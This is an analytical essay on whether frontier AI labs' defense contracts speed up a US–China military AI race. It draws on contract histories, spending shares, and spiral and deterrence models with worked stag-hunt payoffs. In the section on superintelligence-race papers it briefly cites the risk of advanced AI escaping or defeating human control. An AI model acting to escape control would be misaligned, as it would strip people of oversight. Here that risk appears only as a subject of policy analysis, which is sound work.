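# Do Frontier AI Labs' Defense Contracts Speed Up a US–China Military AI Race?

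## What the labs do for the Pentagon, and what counts as an arms race

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Before 2024, some of them barred military uses of their technology. Most now supply the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which since September 2025 has also called itself the Department of War), and some of their models run on its classified networks. China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), are also adopting AI. Critics argue that the labs' contracts alarm Beijing and push it to arm faster. Defenders say the contracts deter Beijing, while a third group thinks China's military AI programme would develop the same way whatever American companies did. Judging between these views requires knowing what the labs sell, how big the business is, and what would count as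 an arms race.

### From a ban to the classified networks

Until January 10, 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses. The company then dropped those words but kept a rule against using its services to harm people or develop weapons, as The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reported. A spokesperson said OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The edit removed an obstacle to some military work but did not itself provide the military with anything.

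The labs began supplying models to the Pentagon in November 2024, through intermediaries. Meta opened Llama, its freely downloadable models, to US defense agencies and their contractors. *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024), Meta's announcement, named 14 partner companies, including Lockheed Martin and Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armies and intelligence services. The same month, Anthropic and Palantir announced that US intelligence and defense agencies would get Anthropic's Claude models inside Palantir's AI Platform, on Amazon's cloud. On December 4, OpenAI partnered with Anduril, a maker of autonomous weapons. Their release, reprinted by ASDNews as *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership* (2024), limited the project to defending US and allied personnel against drones and other aerial threats. Fortune (2024) judged that most military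 work with generative AI at the time seemed to consist of small projects and tests.

In July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded contracts directly to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The contracts are for developing AI workflows for national security missions (Albon 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). Each runs for two years and has a ceiling of $200 million (Bowden 2025, *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts*).

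In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memo introducing the AI Acceleration Strategy, a plan to speed up AI adoption across the department, according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*. On February 27 OpenAI agreed to put its models on classified networks, hours after the government had broken with Anthropic over the limits that company wanted on military use. According to OpenAI's blog post, quoted in Nolan's (2026) *OpenAI’s Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance*, the deal permits use for all lawful purposes and bans using the models for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons.

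On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced classified-network agreements with eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Some reports count seven because Oracle joined a few hours after the first announcement (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI*, 2026). The War Department's official text, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, states their purpose as "lawful operational use" and names two security tiers, Impact Levels 6 and 7. Level 6 holds information classified up to secret, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026), and Level 7 is the higher tier.

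The Pentagon calls all eight leading frontier AI companies, which is a loose use of the term. OpenAI and Google clearly qualify, and so does SpaceX, which has absorbed Elon Musk's xAI. Nvidia makes chips, Amazon and Oracle are included mainly as cloud providers, and Reflection is a young firm.

Hegseth's deputy, Steve Feinberg, signed a memo on October 5 ordering a pilot of AI tools that help classify and declassify documents. A federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic on September 25, and the company asked for a rehearing on October 13. Two weeks later, Anthropic announced a discount for civilian agencies and state governments. Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* notes that the discount does not lift the military exclusion.

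### What the contracts pay for

Most Pentagon users of the labs' AI models use them for office work. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for unclassified use, had drawn over 1.3 million people in its first five months, the War Department said in May, and almost 1.7 million by the start of July, according to Kelley (2026) in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*. Google's Gemini was the first of the labs' models on the portal. Military versions of ChatGPT and Grok joined it on August 31, according to Vincent (2026) in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. TechRadar's *Pentagon launches ChatGPT and Grok models for 'warfighter needs'* describes the ChatGPT version as a day-to-day assistant.

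How much this changes is open to doubt. The Pentagon claims that its staff now finish in days many tasks that used to take months, and that they have deployed hundreds of thousands of agents (programs that carry out a series of steps on their own). But an official who spoke anonymously to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported doing in 20 minutes with a private Claude subscription at home what took four hours on government systems, and being unable to build agents on GenAI.mil at all. The two accounts may use "agent" for different things, or access may vary from unit to unit. Either way, the number of users measures how widely the tools are used and is weak evidence of their military effect.

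Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force, said on November 6 that his team had worked with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division on an agent that cut one cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15. This figure, reported in MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, is his team's own assessment.

Closer to combat, the products are used for reading and sorting information and for planning. Anthropic and Palantir offered Claude for processing large volumes of complex data. Clegg said that Scale AI, a defense contractor, was adapting Llama for planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities, and that Oracle was using it to pull together aircraft maintenance documents. TechRepublic's *Four AI Powerhouses Land $200M Pentagon Contracts to ‘Support US Warfighters’* reports that under the July 2025 awards the models were also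 to run on existing military platforms such as Advana, a data-analytics system, and Maven, discussed below.

There is less public information about the labs' work on weapons themselves than about their other defense work. Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* reported that OpenAI's models would train on Anduril's data about drone threats to help detect, assess and respond to incoming aircraft. The Pentagon has also run a contest for autonomous drone software. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported that xAI was the only frontier lab submitting its own bid. OpenAI's part in another bid covered translating voice commands into digital instructions and excluded drone control, weapon integration and target selection. In a July 2026 statement of principles, quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads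 OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI repeated its ban on directing autonomous weapons.

The contracts cover advice as well as software. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of paperwork on the four 2025 awards, released through a lawsuit and much of it redacted. The companies agreed to build prototypes for fields including intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. They also agreed to comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy, take part in tabletop exercises and forecast the risks of coming models, and in return they may receive briefings on military missions and threats. Google is also to inform the Pentagon about adversaries' AI tactics. OpenAI's amended contract of February 27 provides for company engineers to work inside the military, with possible postings to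 combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations in each region. Such postings would make OpenAI more than a seller of software licences, even if the military used its models mostly to write memos.

### Maven, Venezuela and Iran

Reports that the US military has used a lab's model in actual operations concern Claude, and understanding them requires distinguishing the Maven software from the language model inside it. Maven began as a Pentagon project to apply computer vision, the automated analysis of images, to surveillance video of the Islamic State. Google worked on it but did not renew its contract after employee protests in 2018. Palantir and others continued the work, and the armed forces now widely use Palantir's Maven Smart System, which has long-term funding, for battlefield awareness and target recognition, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of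 the military-technology complex* recounts. Maven is therefore older than the labs' defense work, and a language model is a component that Palantir can add to it or remove.

Palantir has done so. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said on September 10, 2026 that all the Maven work had moved off Claude months earlier, as had about 90% of the department's classified use overall. Maven's users now have ChatGPT and Grok. Michael told reporters that they like ChatGPT "a lot better", but he is not a neutral source because he is a party to the dispute with Anthropic.

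Claude reportedly played some part in the January 2026 operation in Venezuela that captured Nicolás Maduro, but the public evidence is slight. *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, an article in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, repeats the claim from Al Jazeera and does not describe what the model did.

According to The Intercept, the Wall Street Journal reported in March that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Claude in its bombardment of Iran, including for "target identification". That phrase could mean either that Claude summarized intelligence reports about a building analysts had already picked out, or that it proposed the building itself. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg News he did not know whether his company's tools had played a part in an airstrike that killed 120 schoolchildren on the first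 day of the war.

If these reports are correct, the labs sell the Pentagon more than office software. The reports do not show that a language model changed the speed or outcome of either operation. Not every story about military AI is about the labs, either. The Intercept also cites an August 24 New York Times report on fully autonomous drones, but it connects those drones with Nvidia, through its chips, and not with the labs.

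### The sums in proportion

The best-known figure is the $200 million ceiling on each of the four 2025 awards. A ceiling is the most the Pentagon may spend under a contract, and actual payments can fall well short of it. Together, the four ceilings total $800 million, about 0.08% of the 2026 defense budget request, which WinBuzzer's *Pentagon Clears 8 AI Firms for Classified IL6/IL7 Networks* (2026) puts at $961.6 billion. Because the awards run for two years, the yearly share is closer to 0.04%.

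The money is small for the labs too. OpenAI's annualized revenue passed $20 billion in 2025 (Sherwood News, 2026, *OpenAI’s ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*). The full $200 million from the 2025 award is about 1% of that, or 0.5% a year if spread over the term. If OpenAI wants this work, that income is unlikely to be the main reason.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists counted a much larger sum, more than $5.8 billion earmarked in the last fiscal year for the defense work of nine AI firms. Its journalists chose companies that had recently won awards from the Pentagon's AI office or that owned a sizable stake in a winner. This group is broader than "frontier labs". Palantir and Anduril, which feature prominently in the article, are defense technology firms, as is Scale AI for this purpose. Even if the four labs had drawn their full two-year ceilings within that single year,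 about six-sevenths of the $5.8 billion would still have come from other contracts.

| Item | Sum | Share of $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| One 2025 lab award, ceiling over two years | $200 million | 0.02% |
| All four 2025 lab awards, ceilings over two years | $800 million | 0.08% |
| Nine AI firms, last fiscal year (Bulletin's count) | over $5.8 billion | about 0.6% |
| Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, sought for fiscal 2027 | nearly $54 billion | about 5% |

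The last row shows where the large sums for military autonomy would go if Congress agreed. Even a fraction of this request would far exceed the lab awards. Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk*, a newsletter on defense technology, reports that the administration put the request into a separate $350 billion spending bill, on top of a $1.1 trillion base budget, and that the bill will probably not pass after the Democrats' victory in the November elections.

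This accounting is incomplete because the Pentagon gave no contract values for the May 2026 agreements. The labs' current income from classified work could be well above what the 2025 ceilings suggest. Price is also a poor guide to the military value of software that cost billions to develop for other customers. Still, the figures rule out one version of the worry, in which the labs' contracts are a large part of American military spending and China must respond in kind.

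### Security dilemma, arms race, modernization

A security dilemma arises when one state's efforts to protect itself make another state less safe, and the other responds in kind. The political scientist John Herz named it in 1950. It can happen even when neither state means to threaten the other. For example, the stated aim of OpenAI and Anduril's counter-drone project is to protect soldiers. But a Chinese planner who relies on drones to keep American forces at a distance could see the system as weakening China's defenses, and order more or better drones. American officers would then have reason to want a stronger counter-drone system.

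An arms race is competitive arming by rivals at an unusual pace, in which each side's effort is at least partly a response to the other's. It can overlap with a security dilemma, which arises between two states that both want safety, but either can occur without the other. If one state arms for conquest and its neighbour arms to resist, they are in an arms race, but the cause is the first state's ambition. Two frightened states that cannot afford new weapons are in a security dilemma but not an arms race.

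Both halves of the definition of an arms race matter here, but the second, that the two sides are reacting to each other, is harder to establish. Armed forces replaced typewriters with computers because computers were better, and would have done so without a rival. Much of what happens on GenAI.mil looks like that. When a capable and cheap general-purpose technology appears, two militaries may both adopt it in the same years for the same reason, and spending and the number of projects will rise on both sides, just as they would in a race. Showing that the two are racing therefore requires evidence that one side did something because of the other. The reaction may also take a different form, since China could respond to American language models with jamming equipment or missiles.

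Loose use of the word "race" adds to the confusion. When Clegg wrote of "the global race for AI leadership", he meant a contest over technology and technical standards, which companies could pursue without either country buying a weapon. That contest may feed a military one, but the link has to be shown. Companies that sell AI to the military also have an interest in talk of a race. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that the labs' risk forecasts stress self-serving dangers "such as a purported AI arms race". Her complaint is a reason to want better evidence of an arms race than a supplier's briefing, though it does not show that the race is imaginary.

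### The question as a counterfactual

In an action-reaction dynamic, one side's military step causes the other to do more, or to do it sooner, than it otherwise would have. By this standard, the labs' contracts speed up the race if China would have done less, or done it later, had the labs stayed out. The contracts do not speed up the race if China would have bought the same systems on the same dates anyway, however much Chinese officials dislike them.

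Much depends on what "stayed out" means. If it means that one company refuses, the events of 2026 come close to a test. Anthropic's models were deep in the military's systems when the break came at the end of February, and by Vincent's account the Pentagon had moved about nine tenths of its classified use to other suppliers by September. The move took time and effort, but the Pentagon still had a choice of frontier models and was no less interested in using them, so Beijing would have had little reason to relax. A single lab's refusal therefore probably makes little difference to China, at least while other labs are willing to step in.

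If every frontier lab had refused, the gap would be larger, though still limited. The Pentagon would have kept Maven's image analysis, Palantir and Anduril, and whatever openly downloadable models its contractors could adapt. It would have lost the strongest language models on its classified networks, along with the labs' engineers and briefings. The critics are right about the contracts only if China is reacting to that difference.

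The comparison has to remove only the contracts and keep everything else, including the commercial models. ChatGPT and Claude would have existed and improved without any military customer, and Chinese planners would have drawn their own conclusions from them. A world without such models would surely look different to the PLA, but that difference would show the effect of the technology and very little about the contracts.

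China's response also depends on what its planners can see of the labs' work, which for now is mostly public statements. In its May announcement, the Pentagon promised "an AI-first fighting force" and superiority in decision-making "across all domains of warfare", but did not say what the agreements were worth or which models would run on the classified networks first. A cautious planner in Beijing might well assume a larger programme than the known sums suggest, so the small size of those sums cannot settle whether the contracts speed up an arms race.

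## The view that the labs' defense work feeds a spiral

The case against the labs' defense work is strongest if the US and Chinese governments both mainly want to be safe, and arm because they fear and misread each other. Critics therefore do not have to show that either government is aggressive.

Political scientists call this the spiral model. It grew out of Herz's account of the security dilemma, and Robert Jervis developed it in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). Charles Glaser's *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997) treats the security dilemma as the model's rational foundation. States in a spiral need not be paranoid, because arming can be a sensible response to what they see.

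Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) gives an example from before the First World War. Britain wanted a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open. When Germany began building one too, Foreign Secretary Edward Grey told the king that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis agreed that Germany meant its fleet as a weapon against Britain, but he thought Grey overlooked that the British navy could seize German colonies and cut off German trade whenever the two countries quarrelled. An American official who thinks of Claude or ChatGPT as a way to spot an attack earlier could likewise fail to see why the software might look threatening to Beijing.

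### Whether Beijing can tell what the software is for

Jervis argued that the danger of a spiral depends on two things. The first is whether offense has the advantage, meaning that attacking and taking territory is easier than holding it. When it does, waiting is risky and a state needs large forces to feel safe. Europeans in 1914 remembered Bismarck's short, victorious wars and expected the next attacker to win quickly too, which gave every government a reason to hurry.

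The other is whether offensive and defensive arms can be told apart. If they can, a state that only wants safety can buy fortifications, and its neighbours can see that it has bought no tanks. Otherwise, even a peaceful state looks threatening when it arms. The situation is worst when the arms look alike and offense has the advantage. If defense has the advantage, arms that look alike still cause suspicion, but each side can be secure with forces too weak to conquer the other.

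A general-purpose model on a classified network does badly on the second test because the same model can summarize aircraft maintenance records and help pick targets with no change to the software. Satellites can photograph missile silos but can't show how an officer is using a model. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, observe that AI "escapes easy counting", unlike planes or missiles, so rivals are likely to disagree about how it affects the balance of power. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call the military and civilian applications of general-purpose systems nearly indistinguishable and conclude that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed.

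Inspections would not easily solve this. A Chinese inspector would have to read American officers' prompts to learn whether they were using a model to plan a blockade or to order spare parts, and the Pentagon would not agree to that. Katzke and Futerman take this problem from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because monitoring close enough to prove compliance often exposes secrets a state needs for its security.

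The labs have tried to set limits in their contracts. OpenAI and Anduril limited their 2024 project to defense against drones, and OpenAI's classified agreement bans using its models to direct autonomous weapons. Beijing cannot check either promise, and both could lapse. Jervis stressed that leaders cannot bind their successors, and neither can companies. OpenAI ended its own ban on military uses by editing a web page. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argues that states can reveal peaceful motives without endangering themselves only when offense and defense can be told apart and neither has the advantage. If he is right, contract limits on a general-purpose model will do little to reassure China, even if the company is sincere.

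The first test is harder to judge. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who fear that advanced AI could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, which would threaten a country's ability to retaliate after a nuclear strike. They also cite James Fearon, who expects countermeasures to defeat such attempts. The labs' known work includes shooting down drones, which helps a defender, and faster target identification, which can help an attacker. Even if offense had a clear advantage, it would be uncertain how much harm would follow. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, model two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack, and find that welfare first falls and then recovers as offensive advantage grows.

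The difficulty of telling defensive uses from offensive ones is dangerous only when a technology could change who wins a war. Spreadsheets present the same difficulty, and they have not caused an arms race. The public evidence that the labs' models have that effect on wars is still thin.

### A stag hunt with numbers

Jervis used a story from Rousseau to explain the choice facing two wary states. A group of hunters can trap a stag if they all stay at their posts. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, he gets the rabbit and the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers stag to rabbit, but one who doubts his companions will go after the rabbit first.

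For two states, staying at the post means not arming. The numbers below are invented, but they follow Jervis's order of preference. Each entry is a state's payoff, given its own choice and the other state's.

| | The other side holds back | The other side arms |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Arm | 3 | 2 |

If Beijing thinks the United States will hold back with probability *p*, Beijing's expected payoff is 4*p* from holding back and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2, from arming. Holding back is better when *p* is above 2/3. So a government that prefers mutual restraint to every other outcome will still arm if it puts the chance of American restraint at 60%.

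Suppose falling behind is worse, so that holding back alone yields −2 instead of 0. Holding back is then worth 4*p* − 2(1 − *p*), or 6*p* − 2, which exceeds *p* + 2 only when *p* is above 4/5.

The labs' contracts could therefore push China toward arming in two ways. They could lower Beijing's trust, say from 75% to 60%, below the first threshold. Or they could leave trust at 75% but make being behind more dangerous, because an American headquarters with the best models might plan faster than a Chinese one without them. The threshold would then rise to 80%, and Beijing would arm even though its opinion of American intentions had not changed. Critics tend to talk about the first route, in which the contracts signal hostility, but the second depends on fewer assumptions about how Chinese officials read American politics.

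Jervis himself gives a reason to doubt both. He held that the fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more than anything else, and that a state able to survive a rival's cheating can wait and see. Opponents of a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb argued that America was secure enough to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought such a lead would be catastrophic. China is large, has nuclear weapons and trains capable models of its own, so it could probably wait out a temporary American lead in military software. But its leaders may not feel able to, and Jervis thought that decision makers act on how vulnerable they feel.

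Beijing's trust in Washington was surely not at 75% before the contracts, and if it was already well below 2/3, losing more of it would not change China's choice in this game. A critic can answer that arming involves many decisions, each with its own threshold of trust. China has to decide how much to spend on drones, how soon to field planning software and how far to let machines choose targets. It may trust Washington too little to hold back on spending but still enough to hold back on targeting.

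A deeper objection is that the table may have the wrong payoffs for the case where the other side holds back. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the reasoning of those who favour racing toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as able as the most competent humans in every kind of thinking. In that reasoning, racing alone is worth 4 and mutual restraint 3, the reverse of their values in the stag hunt. The game then becomes a prisoner's dilemma, where arming is the better choice whatever the other side does, at least if the game is played once. If China's leaders rank the outcomes that way, no amount of American restraint would persuade them to hold back. The deterrence model, which expects a rival with aggressive aims to respond to strength, starts from a similar view.

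### From a contract to a Chinese decision

For the contracts to feed a spiral, four things have to happen in order:

1. The contract gives the US military capability it would otherwise lack, or gives it sooner.
2. Beijing notices, and takes the contract as a sign of what the American state intends.
3. Beijing does more in response, or moves sooner, than it would have done.
4. Washington responds to that in turn.

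Reports of faster cyber work in the Army and of Claude's use in the bombing of Iran give the first step some support, though they don't show how much a frontier lab's model added beyond what other software could have done. But Beijing acts on what it believes about American capability, so an exaggerated press release could start the sequence as easily as a real advantage.

China knows about the Pentagon's classified-network agreements because the Pentagon announced them publicly, but it may not read them as a sign of hostile intent. Washington has also loosened some of its export limits on advanced chips, allowing sales of Nvidia's H200 to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the US has not consistently tried to race. A Chinese analyst has to reconcile the chip sales with the talk of an "AI-first fighting force".

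The critics' case depends most on the third step. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which American technology controls and Chinese countermeasures provoke each other. This is the pattern critics have in mind, but the American controls are an attempt to hold back Chinese AI, which is a different kind of act from selling software to the Pentagon.

Of the four, Washington's response is probably the easiest to believe. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published in May 2026, recounts how American officials have responded to news of Chinese AI for years. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, a panel with many members from industry, cited China's progress in calling for a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending. The department's AI funding request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion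 in 2024. This all happened before the labs' direct contracts, so it isn't evidence of the contracts' effect, but it suggests that Washington would soon respond to a visible Chinese step.

A sequence like this is less likely than its least likely step. If each of the four steps has a 70% chance, assuming the ones before it have happened, the whole sequence has about a 24% chance. A spiral that does occur may also be small. If China adds 50 cents of military effort for every extra American dollar, and the United States responds to China's increases at the same rate, an initial American dollar leads to total increases of about $1.33 in the United States and 67 cents in China. Spending keeps escalating only if each side comes close to matching the other's increases, or exceeds them. Even a modest spiral would be a harm worth counting, but critics seldom say which kind they expect.

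### Why a private firm's signature might matter

Beijing learns more when a frontier lab signs a defense contract than when Lockheed Martin does, because defense contracts are Lockheed's normal business. The frontier labs are among the most famous companies in the world, and ordinary people use their products, so their military work gets attention that a new radar would not. Some of them also used to refuse military work. Google declined to renew its work on Maven in 2018, and OpenAI's rules prohibited military uses until 2024.

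A lab's decision to sign a defense contract is stronger evidence of Washington's aims if the lab had previously refused such work. Suppose a Chinese analyst thinks Washington is equally likely to want military dominance through AI or to want only to keep up. She thinks formerly reluctant labs would sign with 90% probability if Washington wants dominance, because the government would press them hard, and with 60% probability if it only wants to keep up. When they sign, she should raise her estimate that Washington wants dominance from 50% to 60%. Lockheed would have signed in either case, so its contract would leave her estimate at 50%.

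She changes her estimate only because she thinks the government's aims affected the labs' choice, but they may not have. A lab can change its policy because a competitor did, because its staff have changed, or because it wants influence over how the military uses AI. If the labs would have been equally likely to sign regardless of the government's aims, the two probabilities are equal and the signing is not evidence of those aims.

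Critics can fairly reply that the state was the other party to the deal. The Pentagon chose the terms and wrote the announcement. It also broke with Anthropic over the limits the company wanted, so a Chinese reader can see directly that the American government would not accept those limits from a supplier. That is better evidence of the government's intent than any lab's willingness to sell. But this evidence is awkward for the critics because it came from a company holding out for restrictions. If all the labs had quietly accepted the Pentagon's terms, Beijing would have learned less about what the Pentagon wanted.

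Some Chinese officials may also see little separation between American companies and their government. China's strategy of military-civil fusion draws civilian firms into military modernization, and officials used to it might assume that Washington does the same. They would then see the contracts as state policy, as critics fear. They would also see the labs' earlier refusals as insincere, so the reversal would not surprise them.

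On balance, the objection defeats part of the critics' case. The Pentagon was already building AI for targeting and surveillance before Google left Maven, so Beijing could tell that the US military wanted such tools before OpenAI signed a contract. The military can now also get the strongest models, along with the engineers who understand them. In the stag hunt, this matters more for how much a country loses by falling behind than for whether the two sides trust each other.

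### The talk of a race

Much of the criticism targets the language around the contracts more than the contracts themselves. In 2018 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who studies the risks of advanced AI, and Stephen Cave warned that the story of an AI race could do damage whether or not a race existed. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) took up the warning, arguing that such rhetoric pushes precautions and international cooperation aside. In a later passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh says the story of a US–China race for global dominance began as a fiction and in important respects remains one. He points out that a race needs two competitors trying to win, and that the strong versions of the story come almost entirely from the West. He does see a race toward AGI, but mostly between American companies.

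The Transformer article, which draws on a paper he co-wrote, connects the rhetoric to military work. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that the winner is the country that brings new technology into warfighting fastest. The day after attending Trump's 2025 inauguration, he took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that America must win "the AI War". OpenAI's submission on the administration's AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times. Politicians of both parties talk the same way. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes the Republican senator Ted Cruz and the Democrat Maria Cantwell each saying at the same hearing that the United States should beat or win against China. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the arms-race framing "a critical asset for US AI firms" because it earns them government patronage.

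Critics also have evidence from China that the story is wrong. According to Transformer, China's AI+ Initiative, its main national AI plan, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through industry. Beijing has also made no concerted move to pool the country's computing power, which a state drive for AGI would need. However, in April 2025 Xi Jinping described AI as a strategic technology and called for China to master advanced chips and basic software. A country can want both without racing to build a superhuman machine. It can also buy a great deal of military AI without joining that race, so even if Ó hÉigeartaigh is right about AGI, the word "fiction" does not apply to what the PLA is doing.

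People who hold this view fear that calling a race inevitable will help bring it about. Jervis found an early case of the reasoning in a 1903 British army memo about building a railway toward Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. In it, an officer considered what would happen if only Britain built, if only Russia built, and if both did. Building came out ahead, since if both sides built, Britain would have wasted its money but would be no worse off. Jervis noticed that the officer never considered the case where neither built. Calling an arms race inevitable likewise leaves out the outcome in the table above where neither side arms, which is worth 4 to each, so the only choice seems to be between arming and being left behind.

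There is a little evidence that this talk has effects in China. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a meeting in Shanghai when the White House published its Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. She told Transformer that one Chinese participant said the plan had made life very hard for people in China who argue for safety guardrails. This single remark about a government document supports the idea that American rhetoric can weaken advocates of caution in China, but it does not show that a lab's contract would do so. The rhetoric was also well established before most of the labs sold anything to the Pentagon, and it would continue if they stopped.

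### Borrowing from the debate on superintelligence

Critics of the labs can draw on several recent papers that argue racing is a mistake. But Rendall and colleagues, Katzke and Futerman, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write about a race to build AGI or superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Such AI could give its owner a decisive advantage or escape human control. The stakes are much lower when a lab supplies today's models to an army.

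Some of the reasoning fits the spiral model whatever the technology. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a country's own conduct affects whether its opponent races, so it is a mistake to assume the opponent will race. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear determined to reach superintelligence first, but may feel compelled to try if the idea of a race takes hold.

Katzke and Futerman's payoffs for a race to superintelligence do not carry over to military tools such as a model that sorts intelligence reports. They also describe a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma, with payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for restraint alone. With those numbers, restraint is the better choice if the other side is more than 1/9 likely to show restraint too. The threshold is so low because they think a race to superintelligence could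 end in a great-power war or in humans losing control of the machines, which would be a disaster for the winner as well. A model that sorts intelligence reports carries no comparable risk. Two countries that both adopt one will have spent money and may have made a crisis more dangerous, but each might reasonably prefer that to going without.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can race toward superintelligence or pause. When both fear losing control of it more than they fear losing to each other, in some cases each would pause if it trusted the other to do the same, and signals of intent then decide the outcome. When the feared catastrophe is small and the two are close rivals, racing is the only stable result and signals make no difference. Ordinary military software looks more like the second case. To show that the labs' contracts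 matter as signals, critics would need another reason why both Washington and Beijing would be better off holding back, such as the danger that faster targeting leaves commanders too little time to stop an accidental war.

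## The view that it deters Beijing

Supporters of the labs' defense work believe that China's leaders want more than safety. Above all, in this view, they want Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory and has refused to rule out taking by force, and they hold back because they doubt an attack would succeed. Supporters argue that anything that strengthens the US military adds to that doubt, and that a company reduces it by refusing to work with the Pentagon.

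Jervis called this the deterrence model and contrasted it with the spiral model in his 1976 book. In this model, the danger comes from an aggressor who believes that the states defending the status quo lack the strength or the will to stop him. Those states have to stand firm even on small matters, because conceding them encourages him to demand more. The usual example is the 1930s, when Hitler took British and French concessions as a sign of weakness. The usual example of the spiral model is 1914. Jervis thought each model fitted some rivals, and that the right policy toward one kind is harmful toward the other, because threats frighten a state that only wants safety and concessions embolden one that wants conquest.

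### One changed payoff

In the stag hunt described earlier, Beijing got 4 from mutual restraint and 3 from arming while the United States held back. Suppose arming alone is instead worth 5, because a one-sided lead would let China settle Taiwan's future on its own terms. The other payoffs stay the same.

| Beijing's choice | The United States holds back | The United States arms |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
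| Arm | 5 | 2 |

If Beijing thinks the United States will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 4*p* and arming is worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 3*p* + 2. Arming is better by 2 − *p*, which is never less than 1. Beijing would arm even if it were certain of American restraint, so reassurance would not change its decision.

Amodei expects something similar of AI development in general. He wrote in his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, that if companies in democratic countries all stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going.

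But if Beijing will arm whatever Washington does, American arming cannot stop it from doing so either. Arming only denies China a one-sided lead, which cuts its payoff from 5 to 2.

The result also depends on the two sides choosing only once. If they choose every year, and one breach ends restraint for good, Beijing gets 5 in the year it cheats and 2 in every later year, compared with 4 every year if it keeps the bargain. Keeping the bargain is then better for Beijing as long as it values each year at least a third as much as the year before. This works only if each side can detect the other's breaches, which is hard when the arms are software on classified networks.

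### What the companies and their supporters argue

In *China's AI Arsenal*, published in Foreign Affairs in March 2026, Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology made a detailed case for closer ties with the labs. Drawing on thousands of PLA procurement requests, they concluded that the American lead in computing power, talent and operational experience needs careful maintenance. They argued that commanders need to trust AI tools before relying on them, and that operators need training on systems that change quickly. Because the labs understand the technology best, the Pentagon should hire their field engineers and data scientists as well as buy licences. They found the breakdown with Anthropic worrying for the same reason. OpenAI's amended contract, signed a few days before the article appeared, provides for such engineers.

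Bresnick and his co-authors want the United States to keep its edge, but they do not claim that the labs' work would deter an attack. They expect similar American and Chinese experiments to lock the two countries into "a rapid cycle of iterative technological changes", in which any advantage may be short-lived, and this is close to what the critics fear.

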